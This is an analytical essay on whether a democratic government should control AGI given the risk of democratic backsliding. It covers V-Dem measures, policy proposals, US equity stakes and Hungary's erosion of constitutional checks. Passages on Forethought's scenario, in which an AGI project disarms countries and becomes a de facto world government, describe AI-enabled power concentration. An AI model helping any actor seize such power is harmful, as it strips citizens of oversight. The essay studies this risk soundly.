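# Democratic backsliding and the danger of a state-controlled AGI

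## What is the danger of a state-run AGI in an eroding democracy?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some people want a democratic government to own or direct the first AGI. One objection is that such a government, even if it deserves trust when it takes control, may not stay trustworthy. Elected officials can erode a democracy from within, a process political scientists call democratic backsliding. A government that backslid would keep any AGI its predecessor had acquired.

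Suppose that a legislature places its country's leading AGI project (the organisation that builds, holds and runs the system) under a government it trusts. The head of government appoints the project's director, a committee of legislators hears regular reports, and the courts can review what the project does. Two elections later, the office is held by a leader whom those legislators would never have trusted with the project. This leader can legally gain control of the AGI by appointing a new director. The committee and the courts still exist, but a backsliding leader would want to weaken both, and can now use the AGI to help do so.

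The first government in this story did nothing wrong, and the problem would be the same even if it had run the project honestly and well for eight years.

### Degrees of state control

State control is a government's power to decide what an AGI project builds and whom it serves, through ownership, command or binding vetoes. Regulation and contracts fall short of state control, but governments often start with them. The further the previous government moved beyond them, the more power a new leader inherits. The most valuable power is operational control, which means choosing what the system learns to do, whose instructions it follows and which tasks it runs.

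| Degree | What the executive can do | What a new leader inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Set rules, demand reports, impose fines | The regulator and its rulebook |
| Contracts | Buy services, or threaten to stop buying | A large customer's leverage |
| Binding veto | Block a training run, a release or a sale | The power to stop the project, without the power to direct it |
| Minority equity | Vote shares, perhaps name a director | A voice in the company and a share of its profits |
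| Majority ownership | Appoint and dismiss the people who run the project | Operational control, once the leader has replaced the managers |
| Direct command | Give the project orders, as to a ministry or an army unit | Operational control on the first day |

If the state holds at most a minority stake in an AGI company, a leader can fine, pay or obstruct the company, but someone outside the government still decides what the AGI does next. Once the state has majority ownership, the leader can choose who makes those decisions. A legislature could limit this control by giving the managers fixed terms and a board that the executive cannot dismiss, as many countries do with their central banks, so state ownership doesn't necessarily mean that the president runs the AGI.

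The United States has so far kept mostly to the lower degrees of state control. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee, which is to meet by the end of January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. This is weaker than regulation because it rests on the companies' own promises. Contracts are an older tool. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how wartime procurement turned car, aircraft and ship makers to military production in the 1940s. Equity stakes are newer. Speakers in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, counted about thirty federal deals, including one for a tenth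 of the chipmaker Intel that made the government its largest shareholder. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had floated a five percent public stake in the leading AI companies.

A five percent stake would not let a president tell an AGI what to do, but a government that also has a large contract and a veto over releases may get its way on most things without owning the company. This gradual route is called soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places the United States on that path already, citing the Biden administration's 2023 use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to impose duties on AI developers. Title I of the same law, as Longterm Wiki's *US Government Authority Over Commercial AI Infrastructure* explains,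 lets a president require companies to accept government contracts and serve them ahead of all other customers. A new leader would inherit that power regardless of who owns the AGI.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why control of an AGI project would amount to control of the AGI. If engineers can make an AGI follow the aims they choose, someone has to choose those aims, normally by writing a constitution or specification that describes how the system should behave. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say when the document is unclear or someone wants to change it. Whoever controls the board then controls the AGI and the later systems that the project builds. If the engineers cannot make the AGI follow chosen aims, no leader inherits anything useful, and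 the country's problem is instead an AGI that does not follow the aims chosen for it.

### Backsliding, coups and strong governments

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), defined backsliding as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of any political institution that sustains an existing democracy. She thought the term was too broad to be useful unless broken down, and she identified six main varieties. Open-ended military coups, self-coups and crude election-day fraud had all become rarer since the Cold War. Promissory coups, in which the plotters oust an elected government and promise new elections, had risen from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterward. Strategic manipulation of elections was also growing, with incumbents tilting the contest long before polling day, for instance by packing the electoral commission or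 keeping rivals off the ballot.

The remaining variety, executive aggrandizement, matters most for AGI. An elected leader stays in office and removes the checks on the executive one by one. Each removal goes through some kind of vote, or comes as a lawful decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the people.

Bermeo's account of Ecuador under Rafael Correa shows the steps of backsliding compactly, though Hungary, Turkey and India are the best-known cases. In 2007 Correa asked voters to approve an assembly that would write a new constitution, and 82 percent agreed. He persuaded the assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its lawmaking. Voters approved the constitution in 2008. Correa then changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. New rules made journalists legally liable for information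 that was not, among other things, "verified" and "contextualized", and let the state dissolve citizens' groups that it judged harmful to its security. In 2013 his party won 73 percent of the seats, more than the two-thirds it needed to amend the constitution, and in December 2015 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Poverty and inequality fell sharply in the same years, which helps explain why so many Ecuadorians kept voting for him.

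In a military coup, by contrast, soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally remove the sitting executive. In a self-coup, the elected leader stays in office but suspends the constitution all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counted five self-coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) records another in Tunisia in 2021.

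After a coup or a self-coup, an engineer on an AGI project would know the date on which orders lost their legal basis, and could refuse them from then on. Executive aggrandizement provides no such date, because each instruction comes from the lawful office, under a statute that an elected legislature passed, and looks much like last month's. Bermeo makes a similar point about the public, that gradual backsliding often lacks an event that sets off mass resistance.

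It is harder to tell aggrandizement from ordinary strong government. A party with a big majority may rewrite the tax code and reorganise half the ministries while the opposition keeps every means it had of stopping or replacing the government. Bermeo notes that established democracies also often change their laws on elections, media and associations, and that it is difficult to prove that any one change has a bad purpose. Some of the institutions under attack may be shielding corrupt politicians. Her definition suggests testing whether a change makes it harder for opponents to challenge the executive. A law that lets the president choose the judges who hear election disputes does this, but a tax rise that the opposition hates does not. One such law might still be innocent, but several together are stronger evidence of aggrandizement.

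### How V-Dem measures decline

Because a single law proves little, researchers who compare countries rely on ratings. The main source is the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Nord and colleagues describe its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part covers free and fair elections, the right to vote, the freedom to form parties, and the freedoms of speech, media and association that make real competition possible. The liberal part covers legislative and judicial checks on the executive, the rule of law, and equal civil liberties.

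V-Dem also publishes a simpler classification, *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, which sorts every country into one of four types (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018). A country counts as a democracy if it scores above 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 for multiparty elections, above 2 on the same scale for free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index. A country that misses any of these thresholds is classified as an autocracy.

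- A liberal democracy also enforces its laws transparently and gives men and women access to justice, with scores above 3 on each, and scores above 0.8 on an index of civil liberties and checks on the executive.
- An electoral democracy passes the democratic tests but misses at least one of these further marks.
- An electoral autocracy lets several parties compete for the legislature and the top office, in elections that are not free or fair enough to pass.
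- A closed autocracy has no multiparty contest for one or both.

At the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues counted 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies. Hungary, India and Turkey were electoral autocracies. The United States had just fallen from liberal to electoral democracy.

V-Dem bases its terms on this scheme. Autocratization is a substantial decline from any starting point, including autocracy. Backsliding is a decline that starts in a democracy, and breakdown is backsliding that ends in autocracy. The researchers look for yearly drops of more than 0.01 on the Electoral Democracy Index, and they declare an episode of autocratization only when the drops add up to more than 0.1 within several years. This rule filters out noise, but it also means that the researchers recognise some declines late.

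These numbers are still expert judgments. According to Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data*, an average of five experts rate each topic in a country, and a tiny change in score can change a country's label. Zambia was at one point classified as an autocracy from 1994 to 2004, with a score of 0.49, and as a democracy from 2005, when its score edged past 0.5. In the 2025 data, 21 countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that they may be misclassified. A new label alone is therefore weak evidence, and a large fall in the index is stronger evidence. The data also lag, because V-Dem updates its election ratings only in years with national elections. The V-Dem Institute says this is why the American election scores for 2025 had not changed, so any damage to elections would show up only after the 2026 midterms.

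### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the case against nationalization fits into five premises.

1. State control puts AGI in the hands of whoever holds the executive.
2. An elected executive may turn autocratic during the project's life.
3. AGI would make that turn easier, or harder to reverse.
4. A private AGI project is less exposed to such a leader.
5. Safeguards cannot close the gap.

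If all five premises hold, a democratic government should not take control of AGI, even if that government would itself behave well. Premises 1 to 3 describe the danger. The argument needs premise 4 to favour private ownership, because an AGI might be just as dangerous in a backsliding country if a company owned it. Premise 5 answers the objection that a government could nationalize AGI carefully.

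Premise 2 is a weaker claim than it may seem. It uses the word "may", and a one-in-twenty chance could be enough for the argument if the loss were permanent. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3. If voters could remove an autocratic leader who held AGI about as easily as one who did not, the danger would be a bad decade of the kind some countries have recovered from.

Each premise calls for different kinds of evidence. The evidence on premise 1 is mostly legal and technical. It includes who appoints and dismisses the project's managers, who can give them lawful orders, and who holds the system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). What happened to other agencies that were independent on paper is also relevant.

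Assessing premise 2 requires case histories and base rates, meaning how often democracies of a given kind break down over a given period. The length of the period matters because Nord and colleagues find that the deepest recent declines typically took about a decade. Raw totals can mislead, since many of the 44 countries that V-Dem lists as autocratizing in 2025 were never secure democracies. Surveys of public attitudes help a little, but they are only indirect evidence of what people would tolerate. Forethought cites one in which 31 percent of people in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern.

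No backsliding leader has yet had an AGI, so there is no direct evidence for premise 3. The evidence has to come from what past rulers needed other people for, from older technologies such as mass surveillance, and from what present AI systems can do. The argument also needs a baseline for recovery without AGI, and the record there is mixed. Bermeo wrote in late 2015 that power can be won back as long as some electoral competition survives. She was encouraged by two events: Venezuela's opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature, and Ecuador's president, Correa, had said he would not run again. Ten years later, V-Dem classes Ecuador as an electoral democracy, while Venezuela is among the lowest-scoring countries in the world.

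Premise 4 compares governments with companies, so evidence about governments alone cannot settle it. It depends on the legal powers a leader has over companies, how companies have behaved under pressure, and what a chief executive might do with an AGI. Forethought rejects the premise, at least for the scenario in which the first AGI project grows into a de facto world government. Its note argues that nobody designed or tested corporate governance to handle political power, that a chief executive could outwit the board or collude with it, and that the government would probably step in anyway, in haste. The note does not claim that a government-led project is better all things considered.

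The evidence on premise 5 comes from the record of courts, fixed terms, legislatures' control over money, and treaties, and from technical limits on what an AGI will do for its owner. Forethought proposes a project run by a coalition of democracies, so that the others can resist if one member turns authoritarian. The project would start under interim terms that the members must renegotiate after a set number of years, as Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, did. To defend premise 5 against this proposal, a critic has to show how a leader who inherits one seat on the board could overcome the partner governments as well as the courts at home. This may not be very hard if the AGI runs in that leader's own country, where the police and the army take the leader's orders.

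## Who wants the state to control AGI, and why?

Calls for state control have come from a former OpenAI employee worried about Chinese spies, a socialist senator, a left-wing columnist and, in a passing remark, the head of OpenAI. Their politics have little in common, but each has at least wondered whether a private company should have the final say over AGI.

### Why not leave it to a company?

Forethought makes a systematic case for a government-led project, though it holds its conclusions weakly. The argument has five steps.

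1. Engineers can make an AGI follow the aims that its project chooses.
2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any person.
3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world unless somebody stops the project early.
4. The project therefore becomes a world government in practice, whatever its legal form.
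5. A democratic government is better suited to that role than a company.

Forethought imagines a project that automates more than 99 percent of the economy, builds its own army, disarms other countries without bloodshed and prevents anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project would give power away only if the people in charge chose to, for instance by publishing its models.

The fifth step depends on whom the AGI would obey. If a company's AGI obeys the chief executive, the result is probably an autocracy. Even if it obeys the board, and the chief executive does not bypass the board, final authority rests with the largest shareholders, who are probably a small part of society. Forethought considers democratic governance the best approach to political power that anyone has tried, and thinks governments have far more legitimacy than companies in using such power.

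Steps 2 and 3 are speculative, as Forethought acknowledges. Nobody knows how fast AI progress will become, how long it will last, or whether it will stay inside one organisation. If progress is slower and competitors catch up within months, no project becomes a government, and the argument is much weaker.

Step 5 has a deeper problem, which is that it compares a company with a *democratic* government. Forethought compares the two by how many people have a say. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, and including all of humanity adds less than two more. By the same measure, a national project would lose almost all its advantage over a company if its government became autocratic.

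The note also says that a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it, and can seize it if it grows too powerful. A government-run project has no such body above it. Foreign countries might threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until they got access to the model weights. Citizens at home would have to rely on courts, legislatures and elections, which a backsliding leader weakens. These premises therefore support a project shared by several democracies much more strongly than one controlled by a single government, and Forethought recommends a coalition.

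People can question the legitimacy of private control without favoring a world government. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, notes that AI companies want societies to trust them with systems that may shape schools, courts, health care and national security, at a time when much of the Western public distrusts big technology firms. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, ask whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a handful of companies remake work and public debate. Voters can remove a government that handles these things badly, but not a board of directors. This is a strong reason for public control as long as the elections are real.

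### Security, racing and the gains

A spy who copies the file containing an AGI's weights gets the system without paying to train it. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that start-ups cannot keep out the intelligence services of a country like China, whereas the American government can vet staff, run classified facilities and call on its own spy agencies. He may well be right about the start-ups, but better security protects an AGI only against people who have no right to use it, and a new president would have that right. Secrecy could even make abuse harder to detect, since rules that keep out foreign agents also keep out journalists and independent researchers.

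State control might also stop companies from racing each other. A company that expects a rival to release first has a reason to cut its safety tests short, and good intentions may not be enough to prevent this. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders point out that the founders of both companies feared unrestrained corporate development and promised to do better. Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives then co-opted both companies. A single public owner could tell every lab to wait until the tests were finished.

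Governments race too, however. Jay Clayton, whom President Trump put in charge of federal AI policy in October 2026, told the Wall Street Journal, with America's adversaries in mind, that "the risk of not being first is high". In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought expected that merging the Western projects would reduce racing among them, but warned that it might intensify the race with China. They were unsure whether a merger would improve security, because a single national project could spend more on defence but would also attract more determined attacks.

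Another argument for public ownership is economic. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI companies built their systems from books, journalism, code and conversations that belong to everyone, and took them "without permission, without acknowledgment, without compensation" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If AGI does most of the work people are now paid to do, its owners could receive much of the world's income, and public ownership would be one way to spread it. Kalash compares the idea to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a dividend from investments linked to the state's natural resources, and notes that OpenAI has itself proposed a public wealth fund.

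This is a good argument for a public share of the profits, but sharing the profits doesn't require public control. A fund that held non-voting shares would collect the same dividends as one that held voting shares. A government could also tax the profits without owning any shares.

### Four proposals, 2024 to 2026

Aschenbrenner both predicted and recommended a government AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected officials in Washington to be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed one, and to decide that it did. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, summarises his scenario as a consortium of the AI labs and the big cloud providers. The companies would join voluntarily, for reasons of national security, and the government would direct the work. Aschenbrenner thought the government's chain of command,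 backed by constitutional checks, was a safer guard against abuse than any company's chief executive. His argument depends on those checks lasting as long as the project does, and V-Dem has since stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy.

In March 2026, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were quarrelling over how the military could use Anthropic's models, Sam Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". According to Futurism, he added that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". The journalist Casey Newton said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that he did not think Altman wanted the government to nationalize the companies, at least not yet. The remark shows that the idea has some appeal inside the industry, but it does not address who should control AGI after future elections.

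Sanders has the most detailed plan. In June 2026 he proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. According to *No One Can Control the Future*, a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason, a government-run sovereign wealth fund would hold the shares. The government would get votes, board seats, and the power to "block decisions" it judged bad for citizens.

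If half the stock carried half the votes, the government could block any resolution that needed a majority, and could pass one with one small shareholder's support. That is very close to majority ownership, and so to operational control. The plan protects citizens from bad decisions by the companies, but the government decides which decisions are bad. Much would therefore depend on who appointed the fund's managers and whether a president could dismiss them. Sanders made his proposal while Donald Trump was president, so if Congress had passed it that summer without making the fund independent, the Trump administration would have cast the fund's first votes.

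The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further than Sanders. In a column for the left-wing outlet Zeteo on October 30, 2026, he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the public cannot leave to "oligarchs". Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and another who resigned because he thought the companies were gambling with people's lives. He says outsiders cannot tell whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. Some readers took the column for a bailout plan, because France paid owners large sums when it nationalized industries in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied that the owners should get nothing and that the Defense Production Act could be "the lever of victory".

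The defence law may give a president less power than Ackerman hopes. Title I gives government orders priority but doesn't let the government take the company, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. The political problem is more important here. Ackerman objects to the AI industry partly because it is "embedding itself within the Security State". If a president seized the companies under a defence law, the same security agencies would be the most likely to run them, and they would answer to every later president as well.

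Schneier and Nathan Sanders would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors turned against the companies. They hope that a public owner could align the models to democratic values instead of corporate profits, and they cite the long American history of developing technology for the public good, from space to telecommunications. But an owner with the legal power to align a model to democratic values could also align it to something else, and a new government would inherit that power.

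### What the opponents say

Most of the published opposition is economic. Adam Thierer makes the standard case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects soft nationalization, in which he includes profit-sharing partnerships, as firmly as outright ownership. He argues that people learn which ideas work when many firms try and some fail. Once the state owns part of the industry, officials have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, with no good way of knowing which are best. Thierer thinks broad taxes and generally applicable regulation would deal with the real problems at less cost. He says speech and freedom are also at stake, but he calls the harm to competition and innovation the most obvious danger.

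Reason also points to Facebook, arguing that regulating it as a utility might have made its position permanent. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to turn the largest technology platforms into regulated utilities, on the theory that their dominance would last unless Washington acted. American teenagers were already leaving Facebook: 71 percent of them used it in 2014–15, but only 32 percent did by 2022. The government also lost its monopoly case against Facebook's parent company, which a federal judge rejected in November 2025 for lack of proof. Reason argues that nobody today knows which AI companies will matter in ten years, either.

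How much weight this economic objection deserves depends on what AGI turns out to be, and the critics and the supporters of nationalization often have different futures in mind. If AI companies rise and fall like social networks, a government that buys half of them may end up owning companies that fail. In Forethought's scenario, however, the leader uses its AGI to stay ahead permanently, and users cannot switch to a competitor.

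David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's first AI czar, called Sanders' proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026). He also warned against nationalization in general, while Trump himself was considering public stakes. The dispute therefore doesn't follow party lines.

Another objection is conflict of interest. Kalash doubts that a government can credibly be an AI company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once. A state that profits from a company has less reason to investigate it or make it pay for harm. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suspect that the companies understand this and expect to gain more from favourable policy than they lose in stock. They prefer taxes on the energy that AI uses and public AI models that would compete for influence over the field. Kalash warns that bad nationalization could turn AI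 into "an instrument of surveillance or ideological control", but he would accept small public stakes if a separate fund held them and could not direct the companies.

Kalash's warning comes close to the backsliding argument. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) comes closer. It quotes Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency: "You design against the worst possible case to avoid the inevitable." By that standard, a public AGI project should be judged by what the worst plausible president could do with it. Reason wants developers to train AI models to respect liberty, so that they resist misuse by anyone. This might help while the developers control the training, but a government that owned the project could order different training.

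Hadshar and Davidson make the most direct argument about power. They asked how many AGI projects there should be, which is separate from who owns them, since a government could control several competing labs and a private company could absorb all its rivals. They tentatively concluded that merging the Western projects would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. When several organisations have similar systems, each can expose or resist another that tries to seize control. Nationalization often means a merger, because a government that pays for one secure project has little reason to pay for five. The danger would be smaller if the state controlled the labs but kept them separate, although a president who appointed the head of every lab could still give them all the same order.

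### How far the American state already reaches

The federal government has been buying into private companies faster than most of these writers expected. By December 2026 it had stakes in 41 of them, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Earlier administrations also took stakes, usually during a war or crisis and usually with Congress's approval, as in the bank rescues of 2008. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, says the Trump administration has acted without such approval.

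Intel is the largest case and shows how a government can get shares without seizing anything. In August 2025 Trump publicly called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that he had suggested the government take a 10 percent stake and that Tan had agreed. In return, Intel got $8.9 billion that the government had already granted but not yet paid. The holding is passive, according to UA.News' *Trump considers US government acquisition of stake in chipmaker Nvidia*, so the government has not claimed the right to run the company. Wilkins and Tucker, who support public equity in principle, complain that the deal involved little or no public debate.

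When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the US government got a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions without owning a large part of the company. A similar share in an AI lab could let it veto the release of a new model or the lab's sale to a foreign buyer.

None of this shows that Washington will take over an AI lab. Thierer cites reports from the spring of 2026 that officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about stakes or profit-sharing. In July, after news that Altman had floated a five percent stake, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such discussion. When TIME magazine asked Trump in the autumn about stakes in the two companies, he answered vaguely, "I might. Maybe I could do that," as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Trump says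 the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In the same interview he flatly refused to nationalize the leading labs, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*, an Italian report. He evidently sees a stake as quite different from nationalization, whereas Thierer sees it as a soft form of it.

Events at Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI labs use, suggest the size of a government's stake in a company may not be the best measure of its control. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job on November 12, 2026, after a personal scandal with national-security implications. The board had ruled out his return, but it reinstated him on November 23. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* attributes the reversal to alleged intense lobbying by the White House, and Trump said on television that he "felt very strongly about it". The next day he said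 it was probably not too late for the government to take a stake in Nvidia. The White House denies that its efforts on Huang's behalf involved a conflict of interest.

The government owned no part of Nvidia when this happened. If the reports are right, a president used persuasion to help decide who would run one of the world's most valuable companies, and the board may also have been swayed by what it feared or hoped for from the government. Choosing a company's managers is normally a power of its majority owners, but perhaps a president can sometimes get that power without the government owning any shares.

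Two newer arrangements apply directly to AI companies. One is the September accord, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Courts can't enforce a moral commitment, and it gives a president no right to direct a lab. The accord may still be politically useful, because a president can publicly accuse a company of breaking its word and then offer it a deal.

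On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general, and STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that he had just ordered federal agencies to use it in their documents. Clayton leads the task force while remaining Director of National Intelligence, the official who oversees the country's spy agencies. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. In March, Michael complained that Anthropic wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports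 that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the group.

The Force's mission includes reviewing how federal agencies learn of hacks, jailbreaks and other AI failures, and recommending how the government could respond better, including under powers it already has. The Force is not a laboratory, and the announcement gave it no power to command one. Its first assignment, according to Townhall, is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the government should play in overseeing it. The report is due within 120 days, which is February 1, 2027 if counted from the announcement. It could recommend anything from light disclosure rules to a much larger federal role, but Trump's resistance to tighter regulation makes a lighter approach more likely for now.

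The Force's reporting line is more revealing than its present powers. It answers to the president and his chief of staff, and everyone named to lead it holds office in the executive branch. A later president could keep this structure, replace the people and give the Force more to do.

Congress may look into some of this first. Democrats won control of it in the November 2026 midterms, and some of them had already asked for documents about the government's equity stakes in three mining and minerals companies, MP Materials, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals. DeHaven expects the new Congress to examine the equity stakes in particular.

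## How did elected leaders dismantle checks in Hungary, Turkey and India?

Viktor Orbán in Hungary, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Narendra Modi in India all won power in competitive elections. Each took over a state that already had courts, prosecutors, tax inspectors and intelligence services. Premise 1 is the claim that state control puts AGI in the hands of whoever holds the executive. No government has yet handed an AGI project to its successor, so the closest evidence on this premise is what these leaders did with older institutions.

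Nord and colleagues report that Hungary has fallen by 0.451 on the Liberal Democracy Index since 2009, the largest drop among the 44 countries now in decline. India has fallen by 0.309 since 2008. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018 and India since 2017. Turkey is no longer listed as declining, but only because its decline ended in a stable autocracy. The baseline years, 2009 for Hungary and 2008 for India, are the last before each decline began. Hungary's decline therefore starts in 2010, when Orbán returned to office. India's starts in 2009, five years before Modi became prime minister, so his government may not be responsible for all of it.

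### Hungary, 2010 to early 2026

Orbán inherited a constitution that had long been easy to change. Kovács and Tóth (2011), in *Hungary’s Constitutional Transformation*, explain that two-thirds of parliament could amend any part of it, without a referendum or a second vote by the next parliament. Hungary had no upper house, no federal states and only a weak president, so the Constitutional Court was the main check on parliament. The court was a strong check because anyone could challenge a law there without showing that it had harmed them.

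The electoral system could also turn just over half of the votes into two-thirds of the seats. A coalition of socialists and liberals held such a majority from 1994 to 1998 and used it to limit its own power, adding a rule that four-fifths of parliament had to approve the procedure for preparing a new constitution. The parties then failed to agree on a text, and the old constitution stayed in force.

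In April 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats, five more than they needed to amend the constitution. They first changed how Hungary chose its constitutional judges. Until then, a committee with one member from each party group in parliament had nominated the candidates, so a government needed help from its opponents. Soon after the new parliament met, the majority gave the parties places on the committee in proportion to their seats. Fidesz, which already had the two-thirds vote needed to elect judges, could now nominate them alone, and it promptly added two.

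On July 5 the majority repealed the four-fifths rule by a two-thirds vote. The political theorist Andrew Arato objected that two-thirds of a parliament cannot abolish a requirement for four-fifths, which seems logically right, but the repeal stood. The earlier coalition had adopted the rule to protect the constitution but had forgotten to require a four-fifths vote to repeal the rule itself.

The term of Hungary's chief prosecutor grew from six years to nine, and parliament now had to elect him by a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one. A two-thirds requirement normally forces the government to find a candidate the opposition can accept. But under the new rules a chief prosecutor stays in office if parliament cannot agree on a successor, so a loyal appointee could outlast the government that chose him. The prime minister also gained the right to appoint the head of a new media authority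 for nine years. The same person chaired a council that could fine or close newspapers, broadcasters and websites.

Hungary's Constitutional Court resisted the government early on, unanimously striking down a 98 percent tax on large severance payments to public employees in autumn 2010. The tax had been backdated to the start of that year. The governing coalition responded by allowing the Court to review tax and budget laws only against a short list of rights, including human dignity and freedom of religion. Parliament passed the change on November 16 (OSW, *Hungary*, 2010) by 261 votes to 103 (JURIST, *Hungary Parliament restricts Constitutional Court’s powers*, 2010). Kovács and Tóth point out that the list left out property and the other grounds on which the Court had previously struck down such laws.

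The government had a reasonable argument for limiting the Court's power over budgets. Hungary faced a growing deficit, and the judges had been overruling budget decisions since 1995, when they blocked parts of an austerity programme that the International Monetary Fund required. Kovács and Tóth concede that unelected judges should not make economic policy too often. But the government's case looks weaker after Parliament's response to a 2011 ruling. The Court struck down the backdated tax again, this time for violating human dignity, one of the few grounds it could still use, and Parliament passed another version two days later.

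Fidesz published its draft of a new constitution, the Basic Law, on March 14, 2011, and allowed nine days of parliamentary debate. The opposition had already left the drafting committee in protest at the curb on the Court. To show public support, the government sent every citizen a questionnaire, and about 900,000 people in a country of ten million returned it. Officials were still processing the answers when the draft reached parliament. *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (Halmai, 2018) records that Orbán nevertheless cited them later when he replied to critics from the European Parliament. He said that more than 80 percent wanted a balance between rights and duties, and that other European constitutions were liberal but "this is not one".

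The Basic Law took effect in January 2012, together with a set of cardinal laws on elections and other subjects. Individual members of parliament introduced many of these laws, which let the government avoid the public consultation that its own bills would have required. Parliament can change cardinal laws only by a two-thirds vote, so a later government with an ordinary majority could run the ministries but couldn't change the system these laws set up. *Disabling the constitution* (2012), an article in the Journal of Democracy, argued that Fidesz had given itself maximum room for maneuver while "entrenching their power, their policies and their people".

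The Constitutional Court of Hungary (2012) resisted at first, annulling much of a package of transitional provisions that parliament had attached to the Basic Law. In March 2013 parliament put several of these provisions into the Basic Law itself, where the judges could no longer strike them down, and repealed all the Court's rulings from before 2012. Meanwhile the government kept filling vacancies. Social Europe reports that the government chose judges for their political reliability as much as their legal skill, and Halmai concludes that the new system kept the Court but took away its power.

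Hungary's new election law shows how a technical rule can decide whether a government can amend the constitution. The law cut parliament to 199 seats, with 106 members elected from districts and 93 from national lists. Votes for losing district candidates had long counted toward their parties' national lists. Under the new law, a winning candidate's party also got credit for the votes the winner had not needed. OSCE/ODIHR's *Hungary Parliamentary Elections 6 April 2014* (2014), the international observers' report, calculates that this gave Fidesz and its ally six additional seats. They won 133, exactly the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution, and would have lost that power without the additional six.

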